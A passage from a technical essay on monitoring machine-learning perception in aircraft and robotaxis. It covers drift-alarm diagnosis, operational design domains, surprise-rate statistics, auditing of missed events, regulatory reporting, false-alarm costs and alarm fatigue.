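Prinster and colleagues diagnose an alarm by comparing two tests, one on the inputs alone and one on the model's errors. If only the input test detects a change, the shift is mild enough for the monitor to adapt to. If both tests detect a change, the inputs have moved too far from the earlier data, as when a hospital uses the sepsis tool on much older patients. If only the error test detects a change, the relation between inputs and correct outputs has probably changed, perhaps because a new microbe causes especially severe illness in children. Their experiments on medical spending data showed the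 expected patterns, but the method requires the correct outputs, which are not available to a runway camera in flight.

*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) compares the signs that different faults leave. In the simulation, a spacecraft near an asteroid may have a broken lens, a camera that is rotating unexpectedly, or poor visibility from extreme lighting. A broken lens leaves pixels that stay put while the camera moves. Poor lighting reduces the number of recognisable points, but measurements of motion stay fairly normal. The method calculates how likely the observed measurements are under each fault, then updates the probability of each fault.

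The spacecraft can also turn slightly to make the faults easier to tell apart. Every method tested identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds, but only the method that chose the spacecraft's movements identified mild faults. An aircraft about to land has much less freedom to make such movements. The method also assumes that there is only one fault at a time and that it is on the list.

Keeping a separate score for each measurement can also show an engineer where to start looking. *RAPT* (2026) describes a monitor for a humanoid robot that detected 56 of 63 abnormal runs and raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs. Using the score of the most unusual measurement worked better than averaging over all of them, because problems often showed up in only a few. It remains difficult to tell a change in the robot from a harmless change in its surroundings. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition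 (AWARE)* (2026) says that its monitor may raise false alarms when a healthy robot moves onto new terrain, and leaves a separate reference for the environment to future work.

### Grouping the flagged inputs

Hundreds of alarms may come from one condition, so engineers need to group them before investigating. One way is to extract features from the flagged images with a general-purpose vision model, then cluster the images with similar features. Each cluster is a candidate condition. Each landing should count only once, as in the stream tests.

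The next step is to attach context to each image, such as the place, time, weather, camera serial number and software version. Christensen and colleagues describe a scene as a set of ODD parameter values together with the data from all sensors, which would be a useful format for these records. Engineers need the same context for a random sample of unflagged images so that they know what is normal.

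A monitor might flag a cluster of 60 landings, 54 of them at one airport that handles 4% of the fleet's traffic. Chance would put only two or three there. The 54 landings involve nine aircraft and two software versions, so a faulty camera or a recent release is unlikely to be the cause. All of them took place in January. A reviewer opens the images, sees snow on both sides of the runway, and finds that the ODD doesn't mention snow and the training set has no images of it.

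If engineers test 200 combinations of place, hour and software version at the 5% level, about ten patterns will appear by chance, as with repeated batch tests. They should therefore check the explanation on new landings. The reviewer also needs to label some of the images to see whether the network gets them wrong.

AI models can do part of the review. In *LargeMonitor* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model examines the images least like recent ones and classifies them as showing a new kind of object, a new domain such as a different artistic style, corrupted data, or noise. The learning system then adapts differently to each type of change, which raised its average accuracy from 80.5% to 82.1% in a test that mixed them. One suggested response to corrupted images is to skip them. This suits a learning system, but engineers should keep the images, since they may be the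 only evidence of a failing lens. Someone still has to compare the result with the ODD.

### A defect in the build or a gap in the requirements

Once reviewers have confirmed a problem, they need to know what kind of mistake led to it. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, separates two kinds in *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020). An ordinary bug occurs when engineers knew what the system should do but built it wrongly. A surprise reveals a gap in the requirements or something in the environment that the engineers did not know about.

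A surprise can show that a condition is missing from the ODD. It can also expose a defect in how the system detects that it has left the ODD, because nobody realised that a condition could take it outside. Koopman wants engineers to analyse individually every event that might be a surprise, including near misses and odd behaviour that did no harm. A safety driver may take over for many reasons, so a count of surprises over time should include a takeover only if it reveals a gap.

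Waymo's recalls show why it matters to distinguish a defect in the build from an environment the designers did not anticipate. The company issued a software recall for nearly 3,900 robotaxis after at least 13 cases of cars driving into highway construction zones (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). The cars had driven past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Closed ramps are a familiar part of freeway driving, so this looks more like a defect. In November, Waymo issued further recalls after cars drove into closed freeway lanes (Chen, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, 2026), which suggests the June fix did not cover every kind of closure.

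Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) say in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that engineers need methods to tell whether a system is outside its domain or the description of the domain is wrong. Neither OOD detection nor runtime verification does this. An ODD monitor checks only against the written limits, so if an aircraft flies at 55 metres and the limit is 50, the monitor cannot show whether 50 was the right limit.

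Labelled results provide a separate check:

| | Network is usually right | Network is often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the written ODD | The description holds so far | A condition is missing from the ODD, or the build has a defect |
| Outside the written ODD | The limit may be too tight | The limit is justified |

When the network often fails inside the ODD, engineers can check whether the errors share a condition. An error rate of 20% on landings with snow beside the runway and 3% on all others would point to a condition missing from the ODD. Errors spread evenly over all landings would point to a problem in the network or the software around it. Even a clear pattern leaves some doubt, because the ODD may already include the condition and engineers may have trained the network badly on it.

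### Rewriting the operational design domain

*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) from the target operational domain, the real conditions a system may encounter. Nobody can fully specify those conditions, but designers should bring the ODD as close to them as they can and make sure the system operates only inside the ODD. What designers learn from an alarm can therefore lead them to widen the ODD, narrow it, or improve how the system detects that it has left the ODD.

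For snow beside the runway, the designers could write either of these clauses:

- "No snow lies within 100 metres of the runway." This excludes the condition, and somebody has to check for snow before each landing.
- "Snow may lie beside the runway if the surface and markings are fully visible." This includes the condition, so the training and test data have to cover it.

The aircraft has no reliable way to measure how closely the new road resembles a runway, so a list of approved runways would be easier to enforce than a rule about resemblance. The software can check the aircraft's position against the list, and people can inspect each site again after construction work. For the robotaxis in the power cut, the missing condition concerned the whole fleet, so the new clause might limit how many cars can operate when many signals are dark.

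Designers also have to decide how the ODD treats conditions it does not mention. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) points out that a specification may omit some attributes of the environment, so it needs an explicit assumption about them. If the runway ODD permits everything it does not exclude, it includes every unanticipated condition that breaks no listed limit. If it excludes everything it does not list, the aircraft could never land, because no list can name everything in an image. A workable compromise is to permit an unlisted condition only if the training and test data cover it. An OOD alarm would then be a reason to check whether the system is still inside its ODD.

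Each new clause should come with a rule for the monitor and a record of the images, labels and software version it was based on. Engineers can then run the revised rules on the stored alarms. If the snow clause accounts for 54 of the 60 landings in the cluster, engineers still need to explain the other six.

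## Estimating how much is still unanticipated

Adding a clause about snow to the operational design domain (ODD) deals with one unanticipated condition. Engineers cannot count the conditions they have not found, but past surprises can help them estimate how often new ones will occur. In *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)*, Koopman recommends tracking the surprise arrival rate, the number of surprises in a given amount of operation. If a car meets a surprise every hour in testing, its developers should expect about one an hour in early deployment.

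The idea comes from software reliability growth models, which help engineers decide when a program is ready to ship. A team tests the program, fixes the bugs it finds and tests again, and the number of new bugs usually falls from week to week. The models fit a curve to these counts and extend it. In one of the oldest, which Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto published in 1979, the expected number of bugs found by time t is

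a × (1 − exp(−b × t))

where a is the total number of bugs and b is the speed at which testing finds them. If a team finds 40, 20, 10 and 5 bugs in successive weeks, the curve that fits has a = 80, so about five bugs remain.

That model assumes a fixed number of bugs. New conditions keep appearing in the world outside a vehicle, so a forecast of the total number left would mean little. The rate at which they are currently turning up is more useful.

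### What a quiet record supports

A fleet with no surprises so far can still have a surprise rate well above zero. If surprises arrive independently at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is exp(−r × n). This probability falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. Engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that

surprise rate ≤ 3/n

After 10,000 hours without a surprise, the upper bound on the rate of surprises is 3 per 10,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driven ten hours a day, accumulates 10,000 hours daily, so it could still average three surprises a day. To show that the rate is below one per million hours, the fleet would need 3 million hours without a surprise.

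The same reasoning works when a few surprises have occurred, with a larger number in place of 3:

| Surprises in n hours | Upper bound on the hourly rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n |
| 1 | 4.7/n |
| 2 | 6.3/n |
| 5 | 10.5/n |

### Whether the next surprise will be of a new type

Engineers also want to know whether they keep meeting the same few conditions or a new one each time. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a way to estimate this while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953:

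chance that the next surprise is a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of surprises

Suppose a fleet has 40 surprises in 20,000 landings. Twelve types occur once, five occur twice, one occurs three times and one occurs 15 times. The estimated probability that the next surprise will be of a new type is 12/40, or 30%.

We can see why this works by imagining, for each of the 40 surprises, that it arrived last. It would have been new to the engineers only if no other surprise shared its type, which is true of 12 of the 40.

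The method needs counts of repeat events, so engineers have to keep counting a condition after they know about it. They should count every event whose condition was missing from the design at the start of the period. They also have to decide how finely to divide types. If they treat snow and sand beside the runway as separate types, they will get more types that occur once and a higher estimate. Forty surprises is also a small sample, and a standard approximation gives the estimate a 95% range of roughly 10% to 50%.

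The estimate also indicates how far fixes could reduce the rate of surprises. The fleet has 20 surprises per 10,000 landings, and about 30% of future ones will be of new types. If engineers fixed all 19 known types perfectly, about 6 surprises per 10,000 landings would remain.

### When the past stops being a guide

Both calculations assume that conditions stay the same. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 landings between April and October without a surprise, which gives an upper bound of 3 surprises per 10,000 landings. In January there is snow beside one runway in 50, and the rate jumps to 200 per 10,000. The bound was correct, but only for the conditions between April and October. The Good–Turing estimate has the same limitation, because it doesn't account for types of surprise that never occur in those months.

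Engineers can reduce this problem by counting separately for each season, region and software version, but each count then has less data. Splitting 10,000 quiet landings equally between four seasons raises the bound for each season from 3 to 12 per 10,000 landings. A test for distribution shift can also show when to restart the count.

The calculations also assume independence, but vehicles share weather, software and networks. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a group of robotaxis that became stranded when a concert elsewhere overloaded the mobile phone network. Uneventful hours overlap too, since a thousand cars driving for ten hours in one city provide 10,000 hours of operation but only one day of weather.

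Shared causes distort the Good–Turing estimate as well. If a single snowfall caused the 15 surprises of the same type, the engineers should count them as one. That leaves 26 surprises, 13 of which are the only one of their type, so the estimate rises from 30% to 50%.

The third assumption is that reviewers' attention stays constant. If reviewers used to investigate 80% of odd events and now investigate 40%, the recorded surprise rate will halve even though nothing on the road has changed. Changes to the rules about what to record can have a similar effect. California used to collect counts of disengagements, in which a test vehicle's automated driving ends early, and has since broadened its reporting rules. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that comparisons between data from before and after the change have to account for it.

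A rising rate is ambiguous. Koopman attributes it either to the system becoming worse at dealing with unknowns or to changes in the outside world that mean the ODD needs updating. Reviewers may also be looking harder.

### The heavy-tail objection

Counting surprises and fixing them one at a time works well only if a limited number of types causes most of them. Two imaginary fleets with the same surprise rate show the difference:

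| | Few common types | Many rare types |
|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 10 | 10,000 |
| Each type occurs | Once per 1,000 hours | Once per 1,000,000 hours |
| Surprise rate | One per 100 hours | One per 100 hours |
| Surprises in 10,000 hours | About 100 | About 100 |
| Types seen | 10 | About 100 |
| Types seen exactly once | Almost none | About 99 |
| Rate after fixing every type seen | Almost zero | One per 101 hours |

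Engineers in the fleet with many rare types of unanticipated situation would make ten times as many fixes and hardly change the rate at which such situations occur. Statisticians call a distribution with so many rare types heavy-tailed.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that driving on open roads is like this. One reason is that ordinary things can combine in ways that change what a car should do. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the post of a stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross, and go, but if a construction worker is holding the sign on a pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns it round. The training data probably contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs, so a monitor that looks for unfamiliar objects could easily fail to flag either case.

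Koopman says that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and learned that they cannot catch every such case. Koopman thinks the relevant question is whether they can catch enough to make the remaining risk acceptable, and says that doing so is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. This is an experienced engineer's judgement, but a company with a good log of surprises could test it, because the Good–Turing estimate would be near zero for the fleet with a few common types of surprise and near 99% for the other fleet.

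Even with a heavy tail, one fix can sometimes cover many types. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that hit a long articulated bus because it tracked the front half and ignored the back half. Training on more articulated buses might remove that one type. A rule that the car must never ignore a solid object detected in its path would also cover trailers, towed boats and combinations nobody has listed.

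Koopman proposes relying on remote assistants, people who help when a car meets something it cannot handle. But the car first has to detect that it needs help, which an overconfident network may not do.

A heavy tail also makes it risky to judge hazards one by one. Koopman and Widen say that carmakers usually check that no individual hazard poses an unreasonable risk. Each of the 10,000 rare types might pass that check, even though together they cause a surprise every 100 hours. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole system.

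### Finding the surprises that monitors miss

A monitor that catches a fifth of all surprises makes them look five times rarer than they are. It can also miss whole types of surprise, such as a new road that looks like a runway, and so leave them out of the count.

Carmakers face this problem when they study events that the car detected as problems. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which describes BMW's approach, gives the example of a team that works around the clock to analyse every minimal risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet. Such a team would learn a lot about the situations that triggered these manoeuvres, but nothing about those in which the car did the wrong thing without detecting a problem.

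To estimate what a monitor misses, engineers can audit a random sample of the operation it did not flag. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 landings:

1. The monitor flags 2,000 landings. Reviewers examine all of them and find 40 surprises.
2. Reviewers also examine 2,000 landings drawn at random from the other 98,000, and find 3 surprises.
3. The estimated number of missed surprises is 3/2,000 × 98,000, or 147.
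4. The monitor therefore caught about 40 of 187 surprises, or 21%.

With only three surprises in the sample, the true share of surprises that the monitor caught could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 57%. If the audit had found no surprises, the 3/n rule would still allow up to 147 missed ones, so engineers could conclude only that the monitor probably caught at least 21%.

Such audits take a lot of work when surprises are very rare. Engineers can reduce the work by sampling more heavily where they suspect trouble, as long as they weight the results to correct for it. If they audit 10% of landings at new airports and 1% elsewhere, each surprise found at a new airport counts as 10 and each one found elsewhere counts as 100. Reviewers cannot simply pick the landings that look interesting, because nobody would know how many landings each finding represents.

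Reviewers miss surprises too, and mixing recordings of known ones into the audit helps estimate how many. If reviewers spot 8 out of 10, the estimate of missed surprises rises from 147 to about 184. This correction is probably too small, because the planted surprises are of kinds somebody has already recognised. Reviewers also need the full recordings and, where possible, data from other sensors, or they may miss the same surprises as the monitor.

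Outside reports provide another check. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, according to Koopman and Widen, although nobody definitively showed that any of them had harmed a person. Suppose pilots in the landing fleet report 15 surprises, and the monitor had caught 6 of them. If the monitor catches the same share of all surprises, the 40 it caught are out of a total of about 100. But pilots and monitors may both notice the most obvious events, in which case 100 is too low.

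### Connecting the counts to the safety case

A surprise rate is most useful if engineers decide in advance which claim it could disprove. In UL 4600, a safety performance indicator (SPI) links a measured quantity and a threshold to a specific claim in the safety case (the argument that the system is safe). If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim no longer has adequate support, even if nobody has been hurt.

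For the runway camera, the indicators might look like this (the thresholds are invented):

| Claim in the safety case | What engineers measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots use the system only inside the landing cone | Share of approaches outside the cone | 1 in 1,000 |
| The training images represent the airports in use | Share of landings that trigger an out-of-distribution alarm | 2% |
| The network rarely misplaces the box | Error rate on a labelled random sample | 1% |
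| Unanticipated conditions are rare | Surprises per 10,000 landings, corrected by audits | 3 |

An ordinary performance figure, such as the average time to find the runway, could get worse without affecting any of these claims. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) cites recommendations to assign SPIs to claims so engineers can assess whether the claims' assumptions hold.

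A high-level claim such as "the aircraft lands safely" would fail only after an accident, whereas a lower-level claim about the training images can fail months earlier. *DRSPI* (Diaz and Woon, 2022) proposes calculating such low-level indicators while a car drives. If one crosses its threshold, the car may have met an unknown situation, and it adjusts its driving until the claim holds again. A worn sensor could produce the same reading, however. Every SPI also depends on somebody having written a suitable claim. The last row of the table helps because it covers unanticipated conditions in general, so engineers do not have to name them first.

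### Reporting under the UN rules

The UN rules on automated driving from June 2026 make this kind of evidence part of regulation. Negotiators developed two instruments in parallel to keep the technical requirements consistent, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The first is the draft UN Regulation No. 185, which could still be blocked if more than a fifth of the participating countries object before the end of January 2027, according to the United Nations notice. The second is a Global Technical Regulation, which each country can choose whether to bring into its own law.

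Both rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in a March session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Negotiators were still settling some provisions then, so the final rules may differ in detail from the January draft.

To support monitoring, the draft technical regulation required vehicles to store safety-related data and make them retrievable in standard formats, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Consumer Reports (2026), in comments to the US road safety regulator, describes three kinds of report:

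- timely notification of critical occurrences
- short-term reports on significant and critical occurrences
- periodic reports on broader trends

The thresholds for an occurrence included an injury needing medical attention and damage that required a tow. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a car industry group, objected that these were too broad because someone who gets a bandage from a pharmacy might count as injured, and minor sensor damage might leave an automated car undrivable. The group may be right about the paperwork, but thresholds based on harm are too narrow for discovering unanticipated conditions. A car that gets through a strange condition unharmed would not cross either of these thresholds. The periodic reports are a more natural place for such events.

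Much therefore depends on the guidance that accompanies the rules. According to a status document listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, drafters had finished work on report templates and SPIs but were still working on metrics for driving outside the ODD and on how to turn monitoring results into new test scenarios. A proposal from May, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would have manufacturers analyse every occurrence after deployment but would not require every analysis to lead to a fix.

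Regulators also need to know how much driving the reports cover. Consumer Reports urged the US regulator to require companies to report the miles driven with the automated system engaged, and to ask whether the car had left its ODD and whether it had used remote assistance. If a company reports 20 occurrences in one quarter and 40 in the next, but its mileage also doubled, its rate has not changed.

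## What false alarms cost

Investigating an alarm takes time, whether or not it reveals a condition the designers did not anticipate. The rarer the condition a monitor is meant to detect, the more of that time people spend on false alarms.

### Rare conditions and frequent checks

Suppose one input in 10,000 is novel, and a detector flags 95% of novel inputs and 1% of ordinary ones. A false alarm here is an alarm on an ordinary input. A million inputs would include:

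- 100 novel inputs, of which the detector flags 95
- 999,900 ordinary inputs, of which the detector flags 9,999

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are right, or 0.94%. The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = π × d / (π × d + (1 − π) × f)

where π is the share of inputs that are novel, d is the share of novel inputs that the detector flags, and f is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags. Better detection hardly helps, since even a detector that caught every novel input would be right in only 0.99% of its alarms. Cutting f from 1% to 0.1% raises the figure to 8.7%. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could flag only about one ordinary input in 10,500.

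The number of alarms per day also depends on how often the monitor makes a decision. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested 11 detectors on sensor readings from an experimental loop that circulates liquid sodium. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1% gives about 29 false alarms a day and a rate of 0.1% gives about three. If one reading in 10,000 were novel, one would arrive about every three and a half days, with about 100 false alarms in between at the 1% rate.

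Blakely lets each site decide how many false alarms its control room can tolerate. A detector can raise fewer of them by making fewer decisions. One of the neural detectors produced about one score for every 20 readings, so at the same false-alarm rate per score, it would interrupt the operators about a twentieth as often as a detector that scored every reading.

A stricter threshold also misses more abnormal readings, and a simulation may not show how many more. With false alarms limited to 0.1% of normal readings, the best neural detector flagged every reading affected by a drifting sensor in a simulated chemical plant, but the best one in the sodium loop flagged only 10% of such readings. In both cases, Blakely added the disturbances artificially to recorded data. The two plants are very different, so simulation itself may not explain the gap, but the results show that engineers need to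 measure both false alarms and missed detections on the system they plan to monitor.

### Alarms on days when nothing changed

Off-the-shelf drift tools often come with a standard threshold, which can produce very different false-alarm rates on different systems. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested several of these tools on a public set of about 30,000 census records with 14 columns, such as age and occupation. Each simulated day's data was a random batch from the same records, so the distribution never changed and every alarm was false.

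One of the tools was the population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring. It sorts the values in a column into bins and compares the share of records in each bin with the share in the reference data:

PSI = sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Singh used ten bins and the usual threshold of 0.2. The table gives the number of days with an alarm out of 30, averaged over five runs, for PSI and for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test:

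| Records per day | PSI | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 |

The PSI results make sense because small batches vary a lot by chance. With ten equal bins and a large reference set, PSI on an unchanged stream averages roughly 9 divided by the batch size. That is 0.18 for 50 records, just below the threshold, and 0.045 for 200. If a high value in any of the 14 columns triggers an alarm, a batch of 50 will almost always set one off.

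The Kolmogorov–Smirnov results are harder to believe. Singh reports using a 5% threshold but does not explain how the results for 14 columns combine into one daily alarm. If any column could trigger the alarm and the columns were independent, false alarms would occur on 51% of days, or about 15 days out of 30. Even a single test at 5% would produce 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. Some columns have only a few distinct values, which makes false alarms less likely, but that is unlikely to account for a drop from 15 days to 0.2.

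Singh also tried a stricter threshold to correct for running 14 tests, and reports that it substantially reduced false alarms. But the detailed results are identical with and without the correction at every batch size. Singh gives the corrected threshold as 0.007, although 0.05 divided by 14 is 0.0036. Perhaps the software applied a correction both times. The warning about PSI and small batches still holds, but the low counts are not a good reason to choose the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

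A team can run a similar check before it switches a tool on, by feeding the tool batches of old data from a period when the system worked as intended. The batches should include whole days as well as random samples, because real days differ in harmless ways, such as weekday and weekend traffic, and random sampling removes those differences.

### How many false alarms a robot can afford

The consequences of a false alarm depend on how the system responds. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robot arms controlled by models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A monitor is meant to predict when an attempt at a task will fail. If it raises an alarm, the robot stops, resets and starts again. A false alarm here is an alarm on an attempt that would have succeeded.

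The researchers measure all costs in resets, so one reset costs 1. The values in this table are for a model called OpenVLA-OFT, with a monitor that raises an alarm when the arm has hardly moved for a while:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of attempts that fail without a monitor | 0.137 |
| d | Share of failing attempts that the monitor catches | 0.879 |
| c | Cost of one time step | 0.00103 |
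| T_f | Length of a failing attempt, in steps | 220 |
| t_d | Average step at which the monitor catches a failing attempt | 133 |
| t_fa | Average step at which a false alarm occurs | 61.9 |
| T_s | Average length of the wrongly stopped attempts, had they continued | 116 |
| C | Average cost of completing the task if the monitor never intervenes | 0.297 |

The break-even rate follows in four steps:

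1. Stopping a failing attempt early saves the remaining steps, which are worth c × (T_f − t_d), or about 0.09 resets.
2. Stopping a good attempt costs a reset and a fresh attempt, minus the steps that the robot no longer has to finish. That is 1 + C − c × (T_s − t_fa), or about 1.24 resets.
3. If the monitor stops a share f of the good attempts, the average saving per attempt is p × d × c × (T_f − t_d). The average loss is (1 − p) × f × (1 + C − c × (T_s − t_fa)).
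4. Setting the two equal gives the break-even rate:

f* = p × d × c × (T_f − t_d) / ((1 − p) × (1 + C − c × (T_s − t_fa)))

With these values, f* is 1.01%. Good attempts are about six times as common as failing ones, and wrongly stopping one costs about 14 times as much as the monitor saves by catching a failure. The researchers did the same calculation for a second model, π0.5, and for a perfect detector that catches every failure at the first step:

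| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable false-alarm rate, perfect detector | 2.8–3.3% | 2.0–2.4% |
| Affordable false-alarm rate, this monitor | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate, this monitor | 7.25% | 7.04% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, using the monitor increased the average number of resets needed to complete a task by 0.0835, or 28%. A fixed time limit that stopped every attempt still running at step 168 increased it by only 0.0038, which is indistinguishable from zero given the uncertainty.

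The researchers chose the threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 5%, which was already too high. Another monitor with the same target had a rate of 26.5% on new tasks. The monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons on the usual measures of accuracy and timing, but none did better than no intervention in any of the 15 comparisons based on cost.

A gentler response reduced the harm from the same alarms by a factor of between 3.1 and 13.4. Instead of resetting, the arm paused, put down anything it was holding, backed away and carried on with the task. Even so, no monitor clearly beat doing nothing on the two main test sets. Monitoring did help in some tests with a deliberately weakened model. It helped most where 34% of attempts failed, which left more failures to catch and fewer good attempts to interrupt.

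All 262 failures in these simulations were attempts that ran out of time without breaking anything. If each failure instead did damage worth ten resets, and the monitor prevented that damage whenever it caught a failing attempt, the break-even rate in the OpenVLA-OFT example would rise from 1% to about 50%. The 1% figure therefore doesn't carry over to an aircraft or a car, but the same formula would work with their losses added.

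The formula includes only an alarm's benefit to the current task. It omits the benefit of preventing many later failures when an alarm leads engineers to discover the condition that would have caused them.

### When people stop responding

A robot will keep resetting however many false alarms it gets, but people start to ignore alarms that are usually wrong. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where staff call this alarm fatigue.

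Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients in San Francisco over 31 days. Most of the 2.6 million alarms were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day, or one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false, meaning the patient did not have that rhythm.

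Many of the true alarms also required no action. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, the reviewers confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes deadly heart rhythm. Only 12 of these episodes, all life-threatening, lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment.

Other studies have measured how staff react to alarms, which Drew and colleagues did not. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017) found that in a children's hospital, fewer than 1% of alarms required action and nurses took more than 10 minutes on average to respond. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026), a review of 13 studies, cites one in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing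 or ignoring alarms. The review accepted studies regardless of quality, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

The consequences can be fatal. Drew and colleagues describe a death that the press reported in 2010. A monitor raised several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them.

Engineers who review alarms from cars or aircraft face far fewer false alarms, but the same effect could cause them to discover fewer novel inputs with a more sensitive monitor. Suppose a looser threshold raises the share of novel inputs that a monitor flags from 80% to 95%. If the extra false alarms lead reviewers to skip half the alarms, they will see only 47.5% of the novel inputs.

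A few sources can produce most of the false alarms. One patient accounted for 5,725 of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms that the nurses reviewed (45%). The limb electrodes picked up only a weak signal from this patient's heartbeat, so the software missed beats and raised alarms for a slow or stopped heart. The chest electrode picked up a strong enough signal, but the software did not make full use of it. Most of these alarms were false, but they revealed that the designers had relied on limb signals that are too weak in some patients.

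Another patient set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. This patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat averaging 130 to 135 beats per minute, and the alarm threshold was 130. Drew and colleagues suggest that the nurse could have raised the patient's threshold to 150 and set the irregular-heartbeat alarm to silent.

Engineers who get too many alarms should count them by vehicle, place and software version before changing the threshold for the whole fleet. A stricter threshold would reduce detection on every vehicle, even though the alarms might come from one bad camera.

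### One score, two thresholds

A false alarm that stops a robot or aborts a landing is disruptive, while one that only stores an image uses almost no resources. Engineers can therefore apply two thresholds to the same score, a strict one that triggers action and a loose one that only saves the input for investigation.

Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 landings a day, one of them in a condition that is new to the designers. A false alarm here is an alarm on a landing in familiar conditions. The detection rates in this example are invented:

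| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Abort the landing | Save the images for review |
| Familiar landings flagged | 0.01% | 2% |
| False alarms | One every 10 days | 20 a day |
| Novel landings flagged | 30% | 90% |
| Novel landings flagged in 30 days | 9 | 27 |

Aborting 20 ordinary landings a day would be unacceptable, but one person could review 20 sets of images in less than two hours, at five minutes each. Over 30 days, the reviewer would spend about 52 hours and see 27 novel landings, which is about two hours of review per novel landing.

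Reviewing the 27 landings is worthwhile if they reveal several new conditions, but not if they all show snow beside the runway. Once engineers know about a condition, they can write a rule to detect and count it automatically, so the reviewer can spend time on unexplained alarms.

In the runway experiment, blocking every flagged image lost correct results on 31.1% of all images, but saving the flagged images for review would not affect the landings. Other responses, such as asking a pilot to check the result or retraining the model, fall between these extremes. Retraining can be an expensive mistake if nothing relevant has changed.

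The loose threshold depends on how much time reviewers have. If they have two hours a day and each review takes five minutes, they can review 24 landings. If they use four of those reviews on unflagged landings to check what the monitor misses, engineers can set the threshold so that about 20 landings a day fall below it in normal conditions.

Engineers should keep the threshold fixed and record how many landings fall below it each day. If 300 do so on one day, reviewers can group them by place and appearance, then look at a random sample from each group. Sending reviewers the 20 strangest landings each day would keep their workload steady, but it would hide change, because they would get 20 cases whether or not there was a snowstorm.

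### The San Francisco blackout

The average number of alarms per day is a poor guide to staffing when one event can trigger hundreds at once. Waymo's cars raised such alarms during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when they sent requests for human confirmation at dark traffic signals.

Suppose 20 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 800 cars each ask once every 40 minutes, 20 requests arrive per minute and the assistants are idle half the time. If each moving car starts to ask every 10 minutes, the rate jumps to 80 a minute. Assuming a waiting car does not send another request, about 250 cars would be waiting and blocking streets after ten minutes. The next car would wait more than six minutes, even though each request still takes only 30 seconds to answer.

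Waymo's 829 cars in the affected area stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, according to company figures quoted in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). In 96% of these cases the car eventually drove on. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled cars, but it probably mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

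The delays also affected emergency dispatchers, who called Waymo's hotline 31 times. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stalled car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. According to SFCTA, Waymo told city supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline. The company has since introduced a system for handling the most important problems first.

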